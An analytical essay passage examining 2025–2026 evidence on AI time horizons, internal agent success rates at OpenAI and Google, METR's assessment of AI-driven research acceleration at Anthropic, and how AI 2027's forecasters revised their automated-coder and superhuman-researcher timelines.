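One reason the figures since 2019 barely differ is that METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Among later models, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The change in doubling time from 165 days to 131 is mostly due to which tasks METR included, and over ten doublings it brings a forecast forward by about 11 months.

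Within weeks the new task set was nearly too easy to measure the best models. It had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that her January forecast was much too conservative.

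Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to another platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. All of these jobs have unusually clear specifications. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can test whether it translates programs correctly, so the agent can find its own mistakes and keep working. Long projects like these break down into many short steps that the agent can check.

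Training also favors tasks that a program can score, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and is easiest when success can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's 2025 comparison of messier and tidier tasks could not have detected such a difference, because every task had an automatic scoring function.

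### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update of November 20, 2026 added longer tasks and some that cannot be scored automatically. On the main measure, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the figure from March 2025. Progress was less clear on tasks where success depends on judgment and feedback comes slowly.

In one of the new tasks, a model designs an evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers then score. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, and models did worse at this than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached METR's grade "borderline above the bar",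 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both put the best designs near the minimum METR would want from a person.

Moving up a grade in a year is progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time because the grades have no unit, and a step from "below" to "above" could be large or small. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The growth rate is therefore least certain for the part of AI research that the superhuman coder's successors would have to automate. A superhuman coder needs less of this judgment because AI 2027's definition excludes choosing which experiments to run, though the engineers it describes would still have to interpret vague goals.

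METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for progress in research by counting discoveries. It collected records of algorithmic efficiency for seven problems, including the chess program Stockfish, training a small language model called nanoGPT, and matrix multiplication. Language models had contributed to the nanoGPT record and to one for image classification. None of the seven series showed a clear change in slope, though discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had accelerated. Public records may miss improvements that AI companies keep private, so this is only weak evidence about progress inside those companies.

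### Agents inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a much larger sample of real research work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) analyzed what the company's research staff had asked coding agents to do between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose over the period at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months needed at least one human intervention.

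OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the tasks with vague goals and so made the agents look better. But researchers also gave agents higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the four-hour tasks of July were more demanding than those of January, the agents improved more than the success rate shows. Real users also choose their tasks based on what they think the AI can do, much like the developers in METR's second trial.

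OpenAI's November 18 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 75% failure rate is especially relevant because a superhuman coder must handle any coding task at the company. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

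Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's second report, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal results from OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon with METR's trend and with AI 2027. He calculated that, at 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

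Naam derived the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. METR did not measure these horizons itself. Errors in the conversion affect the ratios directly, and they could be large because METR's own measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

Naam also gives a reconstructed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's internal results with the benchmark horizon of the model that produced them. If those ratios use the same internal horizons, the matched models would have benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

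In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That seems hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Supervision explains part of the difference, since an intern whose work somebody checks doesn't need to succeed four times out of five. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. People evidently find the agents useful on tasks well beyond their 80% horizon.

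Naam responds to three objections in an addendum: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The second objection is hard to test from outside, because Anthropic has published less detailed data and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that would explain little of the 33-fold gap, because the gap compares OpenAI's results with a benchmark score for OpenAI's own model.

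Impossible tasks could explain more. Some requests to an agent rest on a false assumption, require access it doesn't have, or concern an idea that doesn't work. Suppose 15% of requests are like this at every length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to one instead of four to one. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the odds were roughly h/t, that makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long. If 20% of requests are impossible, no task is short enough for the agent to reach 80%. METR's tasks have known solutions, so its horizons mostly avoid this problem.

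The gap looks smaller at the 50% horizon, which is much less sensitive. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon, so a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours at 80% would mean 30 to 35 hours at 50%, a gap of about twelvefold. This estimate is rough, and the figures may not count success in the same way, but it suggests that the 33-fold ratio partly reflects the strict 80% threshold.

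### What the gap does to the date

A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which means a delay of about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The twelvefold gap at 50% means a delay of about 13 months. At METR's original seven months per doubling, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years, so faster growth on the benchmark shortens the delay from any constant gap.

AI 2027's model already included some of that delay. Lifland converted six months on real tasks to ten years on METR's, allowing for a factor of 20. Raising that factor to 33 adds less than one doubling, or under three months at the current pace. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months on METR's tasks, so much more of the 18-month delay could apply to his date.

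Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would weaken the case for the forecast more than a constant gap would. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. But four months is only slightly more than one doubling at METR's current rate, and a gradual shift toward harder requests could hide a doubling. The evidence that horizons grow more slowly on real work is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are shorter.

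The possible delay is still large. Starting from 12 minutes in September 2026, an AI needs just over 12 doublings to reach Lifland's six months on real tasks. Without any speed-up from AI research or superexponential growth, that would take until spring 2030 at 3.6 months per doubling, or late 2032 at six months per doubling.

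## December 2025 to November 2026: how the forecasters revised their model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind AI 2027, published the AI Futures Model to replace the one that titotal had criticized. The new model still used METR's time horizons, but the group relied on them less over the next year, and its November 2026 forecast rests mainly on other evidence.

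### How the new model uses time horizons

The model forecasts when an automated coder (AC) will arrive. An AI counts as an AC if the leading company, forced to choose between the AI and its human software engineers for coding, would keep the AI. AC is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A reader later objected that no company ever faces this choice, so nobody could settle whether AC had arrived. The AI Futures Project agreed that this was a problem but had not found a better definition.

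The model is based on effective compute, and it uses METR's data to help estimate how much an AC needs. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an AC would have on METR's tasks, and the model extrapolates the past relationship between time horizon and effective compute to that horizon. It then simulates computing power, human researchers and help from AI to estimate when a company will have enough effective compute.

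With this method, a forecaster who thinks real engineering is much harder than METR's tasks because it is messier can account for that only by requiring a longer time horizon. Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland 125 years. One reader argued for a shorter requirement because METR gives its AIs only basic tools, and better tools might let an AI with a shorter horizon do the same work. One author agreed that this could justify lowering the requirement a little.

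The new model's dates were three to five years later than the old one's. The forecasters attributed this mainly to assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it fully automates coding. Removing that speedup from one of the old methods had delayed Lifland's median by four years, so a delay of this size is unsurprising.

The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the growth curve. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and a value of 1 makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. When a reader tried that value, the model forecast AC in 2042, ten years after Lifland's median at the time.

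Doubling times alone don't explain such a late date. The best 80% horizon at the end of 2025 was about half an hour, and even Lifland's 125 years is only 19 doublings longer. Both forecasters were using 5.5 months per doubling at the time, which would put the horizon at 125 years in 2034. The other eight years probably come from the model's assumption that computing power and human labor will grow more slowly in the future. Under that assumption, a horizon that grows exponentially with effective compute grows slower than exponentially over calendar time.

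### The argument for an infinite horizon

In the comments on the model, a physicist objected that no finite system can have an infinite time horizon. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model. Suppose a person's results on a project rise with working time t as h₀ + ht, and an AI's as a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead, so a₀ is larger than h₀, but people gain more from each extra hour, so h is larger than a. The person catches up at

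t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

and this is the AI's time horizon. If the AI's head start stays the same, halving the gap between h and a doubles the horizon. If a also rises at a steady pace, each halving takes half as long as the last, and the horizon becomes infinite when a reaches h. The AI itself remains finite. An infinite horizon only means that people never catch up, however long they work.

The physicist replied that AIs get diminishing returns from extra computing on a problem and eventually stop improving. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were a simplification, but said that curved versions led to the same conclusion. The toy model shows how superexponential growth could arise, but not when, because that depends on how fast a is approaching h, which nobody has measured.

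Kokotajlo also accepted that it was reasonable to assume steady exponential growth and a lower requirement. The physicist thought a horizon of one month at 80% might be enough for a superhuman coder. Growing from half an hour to one month takes a little over eight doublings, which at 5.5 months each would take until late 2029. Kokotajlo's own median was also late 2029, although he assumed both a superexponential curve and a higher requirement of three years.

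### The January clarification and the April update

In January 2026 the forecasters published a clarification because news reports had presented the later dates as a retreat from a firm prediction of 2027. They had already added a note to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028.

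Three months later, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task set and added three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Kokotajlo, before | Kokotajlo, April | Lifland, before | Lifland, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of time horizon | 5.5 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
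| 80% horizon required | 3 years | 1 year | 125 years | 125 years |
| Median date for AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The shorter doubling times followed METR's new data, but Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change may have been sensible, though it reflected a new judgment about what a given horizon means rather than a measurement. The forecasters also cited the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. They still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation.

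Lifland explained in a comment why his dates were later than Kokotajlo's. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 months moved AC from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years then moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date that Lifland's own parameters gave. Compared with Kokotajlo, Lifland thought an AC would need to be more reliable and to automate longer tasks. They also differed on how to count the time for work that many people do in parallel. Lifland said Kokotajlo also had a stronger intuition, separate from the parameters, that coding agents were heading for AC in 2027 or 2028.

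Making the required time horizon 125 times as long adds about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model, it added only 14 months because later doublings are faster. As in the 2025 model, superexponential growth removes much of the delay that the allowance for messy work would otherwise add.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were much less satisfied with this method, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could change the forecast enormously.

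They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially. If the uplift is u now, AC needs an uplift of U, and the contribution doubles every T months, the wait is

T · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

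Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 at AC, and that AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The requirement matters much less here than it does for time horizons. In the full AI Futures Model's median case, the uplift at AC is 32, and using 32 instead of 20 delays AC by less than four months. The current uplift is the weak point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on METR's second developer trial. That trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, AC arrives in September 2027 if the current uplift is 4, in May 2029 if it is 1.2, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

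The growth rate also depends on what Anthropic's staff report. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means AI's contribution doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo and the others lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the starting point is too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

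The third method extrapolates revenue. The forecasters fitted the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company devotes to customers.

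### How much the agreement counts

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates. He saw this as some reason for more confidence because he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. The authors acknowledged that they might still have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

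The agreement deserves only a little weight. The three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute needed for AC, so a mistake about how fast effective compute will grow affects all of them. Even the uplift method by itself gives dates from 2027 to 2030, depending on which evidence about current uplift a forecaster believes. The forecasters agreed much less than the methods did. Kokotajlo's overall median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

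The forecasters also compared events with the scenario itself. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of AI 2027's pace. By August they estimated 70 to 90%, and calculated that continuing at 75% would bring AC in mid-2027. These estimates depend heavily on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. They had also dropped some older predictions by August, so the two estimates cover different sets of predictions. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but its mid-2026 account of China consolidating its AI projects did not.

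### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

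The main measurement is Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the acceleration an artifact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

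In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after, could explain the data if we consider only public models. Unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted evidence that included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and METR disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 but must largely trust METR on the 80%.

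If the attribution is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Algorithmic research needs both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold acceleration takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

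In Kokotajlo's simple formula, an uplift of 10 in November leaves just over one doubling to reach 20, which puts AC around April 2027. But Cotra inferred the tenfold uplift from the acceleration rather than measuring it. A reader who finds that uplift implausible could instead conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thought.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It comes after AC, so the forecast implies that AC would probably arrive by then too. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

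The authors named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes to. This was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
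| Extrapolating the labor uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date is also the least secure. In August, the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. A forecast that keeps only the runs with that speed-up therefore relies on a small and unusual set of simulations, from a model under which the new evidence was unlikely. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

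All of these forecasts would change if the speed-up were smaller. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers implies a speed-up of about 1.3 if 80% is again due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a speed-up of about 1.3 would have given forecasters much less reason to revise their forecasts.

In October, Google found no significant acceleration in its own AI research, which points the other way. On November 29, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term to cover AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, and a company can use AI extensively in this way without measurably changing its overall pace.

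Google's result is a reason to doubt that better AI automatically speeds up the company that builds it. It doesn't refute METR's result, because the two companies may differ and AI 2027's forecast requires only the leading company to accelerate.

The November forecast mostly replaces the 2025 time-horizon argument. None of the four extrapolations in the table uses a required time horizon, and one extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, which the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out. METR's assessment does support another part of the 2025 model, the assumption that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could replace the researchers. That assumption could not be tested with METR's time horizons.

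The objection about clean tasks still applies, because Anthropic's index measures progress on well-specified problems and could rise quickly while progress on messier work lags. But if AI help caused most of the acceleration, AIs must already be useful in real research, which has vague goals and large code bases. That would be better evidence about messy work than any time horizon, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.
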